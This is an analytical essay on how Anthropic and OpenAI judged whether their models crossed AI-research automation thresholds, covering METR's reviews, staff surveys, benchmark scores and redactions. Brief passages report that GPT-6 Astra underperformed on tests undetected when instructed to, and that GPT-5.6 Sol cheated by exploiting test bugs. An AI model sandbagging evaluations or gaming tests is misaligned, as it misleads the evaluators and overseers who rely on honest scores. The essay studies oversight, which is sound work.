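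Each reply justifies only some of the changes. The problem of acting alone is a reason to lighten the consequences of crossing a threshold, but not to make a crossing harder to declare. Anthropic could have kept the entry-level researcher threshold, announced when its models crossed it, and explained why it would not pause. Poor specification is a reason to reword a threshold, but it doesn't explain why the new wording should usually be more demanding.

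GovAI was rather negative about version 3.0 at first but became more positive. It argued that being honest about constraints was better than making commitments the company wouldn't follow, and it valued the extra information in the risk reports. But it thought Anthropic could have made more commitments on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals. It also said that a company that blames a lack of coordination should push harder for regulation, and it worried that other developers would copy the weaker commitments but not the added transparency.

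### Telling learning from evasion

Timing is the most obvious clue, but it can mislead. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026, so any determination made in that period would have fallen within about three weeks of a revision. Timing is more informative when a company changes the specific rule that its next model is about to trigger, as Anthropic did with the insider exclusion in May 2025.

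The direction of the changes is better evidence, because a company correcting honest mistakes should sometimes find that a threshold was too high or a safeguard too weak. Anthropic added an AI research threshold in 2024 and a second way to cross it in April 2026. Still, most of its changes to these thresholds made them harder to cross or reduced what the company must do after crossing them. Its changes to oversight mostly strengthened it, by adding regular risk reports, letting its trust request outside reviews, and requiring the company to disclose redactions. Overall, Anthropic has replaced promises to pause with promises to share information. This is a loss for anyone who was relying on a pause, but it also makes understating capabilities less tempting and easier to discover.

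Advance notice would help outsiders judge a revision before the company benefits from it. Under the current policy, Anthropic has to publish a new version only by the day it takes effect, after its board has approved the change in consultation with the trust. A three-month notice period would have made the July wording public in April, before the company had to apply it to its July models. Urgent corrections might need an exception, but a company rarely has an urgent need to make a threshold harder to cross.

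The most informative step would be to apply both the old and new wording in at least one risk report. If a model falls below the threshold under both versions, the revision made no difference to that finding. If the model crosses the threshold only under the old version, readers can see which obligations the company avoided by changing the wording and judge whether its reasons were good enough.

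## How developers have ruled out their AI research thresholds

However a company words its threshold, it still has to decide whether a particular model crosses it. This is easy while the model fails tests that a competent researcher would pass. Once the model passes nearly all of them, the tests are "saturated" and no longer help much. The model may be over the threshold, or it may just be good at the parts of a researcher's job that tests can measure. Anthropic reached this point in February 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6, and some of OpenAI's tests were nearing saturation by July.

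### Anthropic's case for Claude Opus 4.6

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6, like any less capable Anthropic model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR reviewed this part of the report in March and April. Anthropic's argument went roughly as follows.

1. Opus 4.6 can't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, so it is not close to fully automating AI research.
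2. AI research is an "early proxy" for other fields, so a model that can't automate AI research can't automate research into weapons or energy either.
3. A model that can't fully automate research in any of these fields poses little risk of this kind.

Anthropic could no longer use tests to establish the first step, and at least one result was evidence against it. SmarterX reports that Opus 4.6 achieved a 427-fold speed-up on a test of kernel optimisation, which means speeding up the small programs that run on AI chips. The test's threshold was 300-fold, which represented 40 hours of human work. But completing one well-defined 40-hour task requires much less than doing a job.

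Anthropic therefore relied mainly on its survey of 16 staff. It was also monitoring how fast its models improved, and it gave METR results from a general index of capabilities, an analysis of how staff used the model, and examples of the model's mistakes. METR found that this material meaningfully lowered its estimate of the risk, but not by enough to support the conclusion.

### What the survey asked

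The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher (an "L4") within three months. Staff were to assume modest improvements in tooling and in scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks. The three-month window was sensible because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release.

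The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", and its opening line described it as a main input "on ruling out or in ASL-4 on AI R&D". ASL-4 was the safety level above the one Anthropic already applied, so staff knew that high answers could move the model up a level. METR did not think it inappropriate to mention the survey's purpose, but found it plausible that the title and opening made staff somewhat more likely to give answers that ruled ASL-4 out. The opening line mentioned both outcomes, but the heading above the key question referred only to capabilities that "we don't expect to see".

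Eleven of the 16 chose the lowest available answer, a chance below 50%. Anthropic messaged the other five directly. It later explained that each of them had either been judging a different or easier threshold or had come to doubt the model more after thinking again. Asking again corrects a mistake if someone misread the question, but a colleague's message querying an answer may itself have influenced anyone who changed their mind. METR saw no sign of strong pressure and rated the follow-ups a minor issue.

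Anthropic counted the respondent who never directly answered the question as a "no", but later told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". An accurate summary would have been that 15 participants put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not directly answer. One answer out of 16 would hardly have changed the overall picture, but counting the non-answer as a "no" let Anthropic report that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold.

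Even 16 genuine answers of "below 50%" would have been weak evidence, because the respondents' average estimate could have been anywhere from zero to just under 50%.

It is also doubtful whether staff could answer the question well. METR's randomised trials of AI's effect on software developers' productivity taught it to doubt people's estimates of how AI affects their work. METR especially doubted that staff who had spent little time with a model could judge how much better it might do with better tools. Such mistakes could make a model look either weaker or stronger than it is.

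The same 16 people reported productivity gains of 30% to 700%, averaging 152%, according to SmarterX. If every researcher's output had risen by 152%, to about 2.5 times its earlier level, the acceleration factor would be roughly 1.3 under the assumptions used earlier for Anthropic's threshold. A 700% gain for everyone would raise it to only about 1.9. Taken at face value, these answers are consistent with a finding that AI had not doubled the pace of progress. But the range is so wide that some respondents were probably measuring different things, or guessing.

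### Speeding up research without replacing anyone

The third step of the argument is a bigger problem because, as METR pointed out, AI could massively accelerate research without fully automating it. Models might do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people still choose the direction. METR agreed with most of the report's main claims but was "uncertain" whether ruling out full automation was enough to consider the risk low.

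A model could fail Anthropic's replacement question and still double the pace of progress. A model that did nine-tenths of the work on every project but needed a person for the rest couldn't replace an entry-level researcher, because it would never finish a project alone. But with enough computing power for the experiments, each researcher could complete ten projects in the time one used to take. Cotra estimated that doubling the pace requires researchers to work about ten times as fast, so this model would be roughly enough.

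This gap mattered more after 24 February, when Anthropic dropped the entry-level researcher threshold it had designed the survey for and kept only the one for the pace of progress. Monitoring that pace partly fills the gap, but detects a speed-up only after it has begun. METR suggested also tracking algorithmic efficiency and spending on the inputs to AI research, which might give an earlier warning.

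METR thought the second step, that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields, was probably right, but criticized Anthropic for not arguing for it. For example, Anthropic could have compared models with human experts in each field, or asked experts to try to automate their own work. METR did not investigate the claim deeply because it lacks expertise in areas such as biological weapons.

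### Right answer, inadequate evidence

METR grades the problems it finds as minor, significant or critical. A minor issue is very unlikely to change a report's main conclusion, a significant issue adds meaningful uncertainty, and a critical issue would probably make METR disagree with the conclusion. METR graded the "below 50%" option, the doubts about staff judgement and the missing steps in the argument as significant. It graded the survey's framing, the follow-ups and the small number of respondents as minor, and found no critical issues.

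METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on its own tests and months of uneventful public use, neither of which was part of the evidence in Anthropic's report. With only the report's evidence, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It would have asked for much more information, and would have called some of the issues critical if Anthropic's answers had not been good enough.

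Anthropic made its determination before the months of public use, and in early February nobody could know that the model's release would be uneventful. Releasing a model can confirm that it was safe, but an unsafe model would already be in public use by the time anyone found out. This method also fails for models that stay inside the company, where the public never uses them. By late April, Anthropic already had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the risk report nor METR's review covered.

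Anthropic seems to have been right about what Opus 4.6 could do, so METR's verdict isn't a finding that Anthropic understated the model's capabilities. But Anthropic overestimated how well its evidence supported its conclusion, since the same evidence would have supported a false conclusion just as well.

### The terms of METR's review

METR began its official review on 6 March, when Anthropic shared a confidential document with the survey questions, details of the follow-ups, some results from its monitoring and an internal review of the report. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, then shared two final versions on 27 April.

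Anthropic and METR had a mutual nondisclosure agreement, so Anthropic checked the review before publication. Its editorial control was mainly for removing sensitive information, and METR could tell readers if Anthropic had removed any. Because the process was still a pilot, Anthropic also had a veto, which it never used.

Anthropic let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the report. This made the veto less useful, since people would have noticed if the review had never appeared. METR still wants to move towards reviews that the company can redact but not block.

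METR wrote two versions of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report. The original reviews the report as it stood on 27 April. The updated version assumes that Anthropic would state that a respondent had never directly answered the key question, and would add the word "modest" to its description of the scaffolding improvements. Without that word, Anthropic slightly overstated the survey's result, because staff had judged only what the model could do with modest improvements. METR recommends reading the original and promised another update if Anthropic's actual changes affected METR's opinion.

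METR would probably not have found the miscount without access to confidential evidence. Anthropic had reported in the model's system card that five people initially gave other answers, but METR learned only from Anthropic that one of the five had never answered the question.

### OpenAI's tests for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI responded to the same problem with new tests. In its system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, published in July 2026, OpenAI said that one of its older tests of AI self-improvement was becoming saturated and that another contained problems no model could have solved under the test conditions. OpenAI replaced both with five more realistic tests, which it used again for GPT-6 Astra in September.

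The most telling of these uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own research experiments, which took experienced researchers hours or days to resolve. Six of the tasks involve finding misaligned behaviour, or faults in a model's training environment, without any hint of what to look for. The other tests ask a model to:

- write fast kernels for OpenAI's own hardware
- speed up the training of a small language model
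- improve a small open model in five hours on a single chip
- solve 72 machine-learning competition problems.

OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra did not reach the High level for self-improvement, at which a model helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer. Astra scored 78.05% on the debugging test, equivalent to solving 32 of the 41 problems. OpenAI noted that this score was below its "indicative threshold" for High and that models still solved only a subset of the hard debugging tasks.

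The finding depends heavily on where OpenAI put that threshold and why. For its biology tests, OpenAI gives each threshold and explains where it came from. The threshold for one test of laboratory troubleshooting, for example, is 54%, based on how well 19 scientists with PhDs did. OpenAI gives neither a number nor a reason for the debugging test. The threshold must be at least 33 problems out of 41, or 80.5%, so Astra missed it by between one and nine problems.

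If the 41 bugs are a fair sample of the bugs OpenAI's researchers face, a score of 78% has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, or nearly three bugs. A narrow miss would therefore be within the test's margin of error.

It is also unclear what a score of 78% implies about the High level. An engineer who could fix 32 of 41 bugs that had delayed experienced researchers would be a very useful assistant. But engineers also have to decide what to build, notice when a project is going wrong and work with colleagues, and a debugging test covers little of that. Reasonable people could therefore accept or doubt OpenAI's conclusion.

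Some of the other tests can't rule out much. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at speeding up the training of a small model, and OpenAI cautioned that success on such a small task doesn't demonstrate an ability to run training at the frontier. That caution is correct, but it would apply equally to a model that could easily run frontier training, so it isn't evidence either way about whether Astra can.

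#### Two standards of caution

OpenAI was more cautious about biology. Astra exceeded the indicative threshold for the High level on three of four biology tests, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution. OpenAI also counted Astra's refusals to answer dangerous questions as successes, which gives an upper bound on the model's ability. On one test, this raised the score from 63% to 90%, above the threshold.

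OpenAI used the self-improvement scores without adjusting them. It tried various prompts and scaffolds, and acknowledged that its tests in general give only a lower bound on what a model can do. A lower bound below a threshold doesn't show that the model itself is below it. OpenAI made a similar choice in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, where it treated weak evidence of autonomy as a reason not to require safeguards.

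A model could also lower its own scores. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform deliberately on tests, it avoided detection. There is no sign that Astra underperformed deliberately on the self-improvement tests, and Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was no less accurate when it had an incentive to answer incorrectly. But a developer that rules out a threshold because of low scores is still assuming that the model tried to do well.

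#### What outsiders checked

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI and judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. METR could not get a reliable result from its main measure, the time horizon, which is based on how long people take to do the software tasks that a model can complete alone. The model cheated unusually often, for example by exploiting bugs in the tests, and its score depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts. METR instead relied on other test results and on incident reports that OpenAI shared.

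METR's judgement partly answers the complaint in *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* that nobody outside the company had evaluated self-improvement in GPT-5.5. But that judgement concerned full automation, OpenAI's Critical level, so it doesn't settle whether GPT-5.6 Sol was as useful as a mid-career engineer. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported outside evaluations of biology, cybersecurity and monitoring, but none in its section on self-improvement.

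The article proposes that OpenAI halt development when an independent body finds that a model's time horizon has passed two months, roughly the time a good researcher needs to write a paper for a leading conference. This threshold would be clearer than "superhuman research-scientist agent", but METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that an independent evaluator might not be able to tell whether a model had passed it.

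### A High rating eleven weeks later

On 17 November, 75 days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and rated it High for self-improvement. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol stayed below High. Mowshowitz thought the High rating was unsurprising given the model's underlying capabilities, and praised OpenAI for "admitting this rather than dodging".

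If successive models improve steadily, one must eventually cross the threshold, and the model before it will usually have been close. A crossing could therefore come soon after the September "no" even if that finding was right, though it might also mean the finding was wrong. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 system card separates the tests the company used to assess the High level from those it ran only for information. Running the first group on the September model, with the same elicitation and thresholds, would be a good way to check the earlier finding.

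OpenAI also had little reason to avoid a High rating for AI research in September. The main consequence would have been stronger security, and Astra's Critical rating for cybersecurity had already led the company to encrypt the model, isolate it more strictly and monitor its work. OpenAI might have disliked the publicity, but understating Astra's research ability would have saved it little money.

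OpenAI called GPT-6.2 Astra the first model it was deploying externally that met the High threshold, which leaves open whether an unreleased model had already met it.

### When an old finding covers a new model

A developer can also rule out a threshold by relying on an earlier finding. Anthropic did this when it applied its conclusion about Opus 4.6 to all its less capable models. This inference is sound if the company has ranked its models correctly, because a weaker model shouldn't be able to automate research that a stronger one can't.

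Applying an old finding to a stronger model is riskier. Google DeepMind initially did this with its February 2026 Deep Think update, when it told the Midas Project that the earlier model's evaluations still applied. Its framework lets it treat any model below an alert threshold as below the full research level, so a test result can be reassuring only for the tested model and weaker ones. Google has to repeat the tests after a "material" improvement, but it decides what counts as material.

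### Bias, haste or immature methods

The table compares the weaknesses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's findings with the forms of understatement described earlier. Each weakness has at least one plausible innocent explanation.

| Weakness | Form it resembles | Could haste or immature methods explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's lowest survey answer was "below 50%" | Resolving ambiguity downwards | Yes. A survey designer could easily overlook the need for a lower option |
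| The survey's title and headings hinted at the expected result | Unconscious bias | Yes, though a neutral heading would have taken no longer to write |
| Anthropic queried only the five higher-risk answers | Unconscious bias | Partly. Surprising answers invite questions, but 11 more messages would have been cheap |
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no" | False statement, if deliberate | Yes. It looks like a careless summary |
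| Anthropic left out the word "modest" | Selective reporting | Yes. It is an easy slip in editing |
| Anthropic used a question about replacing staff to dismiss a risk from faster research | Resolving ambiguity downwards | Yes. It wrote the survey before it changed the threshold |
| OpenAI's text gave no number for the debugging threshold | Selective reporting | Partly. The test was new, but OpenAI must have had a number |
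| OpenAI treated scores that are lower bounds as enough to rule out High | Weak elicitation | Yes. Nobody has a good way to calculate an upper bound for research ability |
| OpenAI declared High 75 days after ruling it out | Late determination | Yes. Steady improvement would look the same |

All six weaknesses in Anthropic's survey made the model look less capable or the evidence of low risk look stronger. If careless mistakes were equally likely to go either way, all six would go this way one time in 64. That calculation exaggerates how suspicious the pattern is, because the mistakes came from one small group working on one survey. METR was also checking whether the evidence supported a claim of low risk, so it had more reason to look for mistakes that made the risk seem too low.

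Anthropic's openness with METR is evidence against deliberate deception. Anthropic publicly disclosed the five original answers, gave METR the survey questions and the details of the follow-ups, and let METR publish criticism that Anthropic could have blocked. A company trying to hide that a model had crossed a threshold would have been foolish to do any of this. Unconscious bias fits the evidence better, since people who sincerely believe a model is below a threshold will naturally question only the colleagues who disagree.

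## The threshold Anthropic declared met in November 2026

Anthropic published its next risk report, a 186-page document covering February to July, on 14 August 2026. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's best tests of research tasks had saturated by then, and it kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low" with noticeably less conviction. That rating now depended mainly on how much AI had sped up the company's work. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic described its research as significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. Eighty-eight days after publishing the report, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold.

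### Fifteen days of filings

Before selling shares to the American public, a company must file a document describing its business and the risks of investing in it. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. Zinner reports that the filing warned investors that Anthropic might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterward.

Anthropic amended this passage on 2 November to admit that it had "in the past not identified" such an acceleration until afterwards, and to add that it "may imminently meet" its research threshold.

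METR published its findings three days later. On 9 November, Anthropic issued the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest model. Anthropic concluded that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and did not seem close to being able to replace the company's research staff.

In a second amendment the next day, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed in current models. It also deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. It was still assessing the data and working out the implications, and promised further reports.

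On 12 November, Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Someone who followed the company's safety policy but not its share offering could easily have missed the news.

### What METR could examine

METR's two documents of 5 November were an estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing in October and a review of what the company had written in August about automated research.

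Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's arrangement with Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

METR had unusually deep access. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list, which includes measurements from different stages of training, benchmark scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's analyses of the speed-up, and forecasts for a future model. METR also learned when each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that these dates put models the public never used on the same timeline as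 released ones.

METR controlled its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR didn't try the unreleased models itself, and hadn't asked to. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion about it.

METR disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that criticising Anthropic's redactions could affect its future access to companies. Unlike Gujarat's auditors, who depended on their clients for fees, METR depends on AI companies for data.

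### Whether the pace had doubled

METR's main public measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR calculated an acceleration factor by dividing the rate at which Anthropic's scores rose after October 2025 by the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. If scores had risen by 10 points a year in the earlier period and 19 in the later one, the factor would be 1.9.

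| METR's estimate | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's benchmark scores | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores under other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement, including evidence it could not publish | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. That assumption matters because newer models differ from older ones mainly on the hardest tasks, so the size of their lead depends on how much harder those tasks are. METR thought most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. From the same test results, a careful analyst could therefore have reported that progress had barely accelerated or that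 its pace had nearly tripled.

METR's figure was lower when it included other developers' models, and it had two possible explanations. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, making the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tailor its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. Most of METR's team settled on a doubling for well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and answers that a computer can grade. Nobody knows how far the gains extend to messier work, such as deciding which experiments are worth running.

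Mowshowitz notes that someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. Adding the newest unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9 and made a single jump much less plausible. Outsiders without access to those models would have had good reason to believe a company that denied a lasting acceleration.

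### Whether AI caused it

Anthropic's threshold also requires that automation plausibly caused a substantial part of the doubling. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, with substantial uncertainty. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large role in late 2025.

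Anthropic's staff also disagreed about the cause. One researcher told METR that staff now tested many more ideas with AI's help, including kinds they once skipped because the experiment would have taken a day or two to set up. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal emoji polls, staff estimated that the company's best internal model sped them up about 12-fold on average. This is close to the tenfold speed-up that Cotra estimated a doubling would require, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

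Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that AI's share of the acceleration is below half. Ruling out training compute doesn't rule out the compute researchers use for experiments, which Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to increase as AI gave its researchers more ideas to test. In the model Tadepalli uses, software progress rises with labour to the power 0.55 and with research compute to the power 0.45. Increasing labour alone tenfold would make progress about 3.5 times as fast, but if research compute also rose tenfold, progress would be ten times as fast.

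Tadepalli's objection may not change whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. A share of 45% could still count as "substantial", and one could argue that AI also caused the extra compute by making it worth buying. But the policy explicitly lists compute among the other causes, so two honest assessors could attribute the same experiments differently. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which accepts METR's 80%, estimates that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic could still have crossed the threshold at that rate, since the policy does not require AI to have produced the whole doubling.

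Finally, the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent this over the following year. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, though researchers described "signs of life" suggesting it might soon.

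### The figure behind "less than a factor of 2"

In its second document, METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but disagreed with how Anthropic had described the acceleration to the public.

METR calculated from figures in the private version of the August report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration factor of 1.97. In the policy's example, that would be a 76-fold gain in a year instead of an 81-fold one. At that rate, a company would need about 371 days to make two years of baseline progress, so it would miss the threshold by less than a week.

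The public wording was true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it would also have been true of 1.2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. According to Chan and Huamani, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

Brinsa quotes another passage from the private version, where Anthropic wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". The company also thought its central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, so "less than a factor of 2" was probably its honest best guess. But the public version didn't show how close that guess was to the threshold, or that Anthropic thought the true figure might be above it.

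This resembles selective reporting. METR's verdict is stronger evidence of understatement than anything in its review of the February report, because someone who had seen the private figures found that the public version made them seem too low. In the February review, METR thought Anthropic had reached the right conclusion with too little evidence. The verdict doesn't establish that Anthropic intended to understate the figure, which it might have withheld as commercially sensitive. But that excuse is weak, because "roughly two" wouldn't have revealed much more to a competitor than "less than two" did.

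Anthropic's August determination may still have been right. METR thought it plausible that the threshold had been crossed by 15 July, but most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. A plausible crossing would have counted as meeting the threshold under a strict rule-out standard, but Anthropic's policy doesn't use one.

Cotra thought the threshold had already been crossed by the time METR published its findings. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the unredacted version, and based this opinion on the public findings and the wording of Anthropic's policy. If Anthropic's progress had doubled and AI was the main reason, the test appeared to be met.

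One weakness in this reading is the baseline. Anthropic has to double the fastest pace it sustained without much help from AI, while METR used the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025. Brinsa notes that Anthropic may have had a slow stretch before late 2025. If its fastest sustained pace was 20% above METR's baseline, METR's benchmark factor of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6. Cotra's reading could still be right, because the policy also counts a doubling that the company expects.

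### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's documents, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed material included important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models. METR could tell readers when a redaction mattered to its conclusions, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss.

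Anthropic said the redactions were meant to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, acknowledged on X that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that competitors could learn from the details how to speed up and that the material had commercial value. The concern about acceleration is reasonable. If research automation is dangerous because of its speed, publishing the techniques behind it could add to the danger.

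METR noted that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Outsiders cannot check the August determination that the threshold had not been met or the November determination that it had. The redactions matter especially for the November determination because Anthropic based it partly on forecasts, which are redacted. Anthropic has not said which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

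McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, is one of the two people who decide whether the threshold has been met. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. This suggests that at least one of the two did not consider the question clear-cut shortly before Anthropic declared the threshold met.

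### How a company can cross when no model does

Anthropic declared the threshold met one day after concluding that its newest model had not met it. Both conclusions can be true, because a model's abilities at one moment don't show how quickly its developer is improving. Two companies could release equally capable models on the same day, one after a year of work and the other after two.

The policy therefore lets Anthropic declare the threshold met based on the pace of progress across several models, including progress it expects from future ones. Suppose its index had been rising by 10 points a year, and its newest model, arriving a year after the baseline period, scores 19 points higher. Progress has been 1.9 times as fast as before, just short of a doubling. If Anthropic is confident that a model due three months later will score 27 points above the starting score, it expects a gain of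 27 points in 15 months, or 21.6 a year. That is about 2.2 times the earlier rate, so Anthropic can declare the threshold met now, even though no existing model shows a doubling.

Anthropic admits in the filing that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators", which is a good reason to allow a declaration based on expectation. But "expect" has no stated time horizon or confidence level, which makes it easier to justify either an early or a late declaration.

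The company-wide route also leaves a gap in the rules on outside review, which can require a full review only for "highly capable" models. If the company has crossed the threshold but none of its current models has, Anthropic could argue that it has no highly capable model. The more natural reading is that the company-wide finding is enough, because Anthropic's plans at the threshold already include risk reports open to at least one outside reviewer.

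### What followed

Declaring the threshold met committed Anthropic to the security projects, logging, alignment assessments and internal testing already described. The logging addresses a danger the company had disclosed to investors, that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude does more of the work. The policy allows at most six months between risk reports, so the next one is due by mid-February 2027 and should give outsiders their first chance to see whether this work is under way.

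On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced two further measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). To improve security and alignment, the company had delayed its next model's pretraining (the main and most expensive stage of training) by at least six weeks, until January. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, the company would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

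The waiting period directly slows the process that the threshold is meant to detect, because a new model cannot help build its successor while it waits. If Anthropic produced a new frontier model every three months, a 14-day wait would take up about 15% of the gap between models. The loss from the six-week training delay is harder to estimate. At twice the old pace, six weeks would produce 12 weeks of baseline progress, but Anthropic would lose less than that because smaller-scale research continues.

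Neither measure is among the policy's listed plans for the threshold, and the policy requires a delay only when Anthropic has a clear lead or its competitors can all make a strong case for safety. Anthropic therefore seems to have done more than a "yes" required. In October, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the share-offering document that Anthropic would bring in embedded evaluators but would not otherwise slow down alone. The November delay went further than that. It came only 20 days after the determination, but the timing alone doesn't show that the determination caused it.

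### Where the predictions hold and where they fail

The incentive argument predicts findings just below the threshold, such as the factor of 1.97, and late recognition that the threshold has been crossed. If Anthropic had crossed it by 15 July, as METR thought plausible, its declaration came at least 118 days later. Anthropic also admitted that it had recognized an earlier acceleration only afterwards. This fits the argument too, but an honest company with slow indicators would make the same mistake.

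The August finding looks worse because the policy counts an expected doubling. A company that measures 1.97 and believes its pace is still rising should expect to reach 2 soon. Anthropic's best defence is that it thought the 1.97 was probably too high. Without knowing its August forecasts, outsiders can't tell whether it already expected a doubling and set that expectation aside.

Comparing Anthropic's statements to different audiences gives less support. Anthropic told readers of its August risk report that it had not crossed the threshold, then told investors in November that it had. Nearly three months of progress separated the two statements, so the difference doesn't show that it hid from one audience what it told the other. The system card and the filing were only a day apart, but the system card concerned a single model and the filing the whole company.

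The declaration itself is the hardest fact for the incentive argument to explain, because if Anthropic had a strong motive to understate in November, something outweighed it. Anthropic could easily have said the threshold was unmet. That was the policy's default, the company's newest model did not meet the threshold, its staff disagreed about the cause of the speed-up, and reasonable analyses gave factors as low as 1.1. It still declared the threshold met, based on forecasts that no outsider could have used to criticize it for not doing so.

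### Why Anthropic declared in November

Honest uncertainty could account for most of the sequence. A company near the threshold with a wide margin of error might reasonably lean towards "no" in August and "yes" after three more months of rapid progress. People with no stake in the answer also underestimated the acceleration. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected it to be substantial, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. In the August report, Anthropic also disclosed an embarrassing 11-month gap in its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, which it had not noticed earlier. This disclosure makes a general policy of concealment less likely. But uncertainty does not explain why the public version left out how uncertain Anthropic was.

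Milder consequences must have made it easier for Anthropic to declare the threshold met. Before the February 2026 rewrite, a finding like November's could have stopped the company's work, but under the current policy it could make the declaration and keep working. This fits the prediction that a company will declare sooner when the consequences are milder. But the consequences were the same in August, when Anthropic concluded that it had not crossed the threshold, so they explain why it could declare without stopping work but not why it changed its answer.

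The share offering did change between August and November. Investors can sue over a materially false or misleading claim in a registration statement, and the wording about acceleration became more candid with each of the three versions. In the earlier invented example, declaring meant a net loss of 80 and discovery meant a loss of 300, so silence was the better choice only while the chance of discovery was below 27%. If an investor lawsuit tripled the loss from discovery to 900, that figure would fall to about 9%.

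Legal risk explains where and how Anthropic disclosed the finding better than it explains the finding itself. Investors could also sue over a false claim that the threshold had been crossed, and "may imminently meet" had already warned them that this could happen. No public evidence shows whether Anthropic's lawyers thought that warning was enough or insisted on a firm answer once the company's own staff expected a doubling.

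METR's publication may also have pressured Anthropic into the determination. METR's fieldwork ended on 29 October, Anthropic added "may imminently" on 2 November, and Anthropic made the determination five days after METR published. Once an independent group had reported a doubling, Anthropic would have found it awkward to defend another "no". But Anthropic had invited METR in, given it the data and let it publish the criticism of the August report, which a company determined to hide a crossing would be unlikely to do. METR's analysis could also have persuaded Anthropic's own researchers, in which case the outside review improved the finding without any pressure.

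These explanations can all be partly true. The dates of Anthropic's internal forecasts would be the most useful evidence for distinguishing them. If the company first expected a doubling in late October, honest uncertainty explains the timing well. If its forecasts already showed one in early August, the determination was late by Anthropic's own rule, and the prospect of lawsuits or of METR's report becomes a more likely reason for the change. METR saw some of those forecasts but can't describe them because of Anthropic's redactions.

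## Reasons to declare early or to overstate

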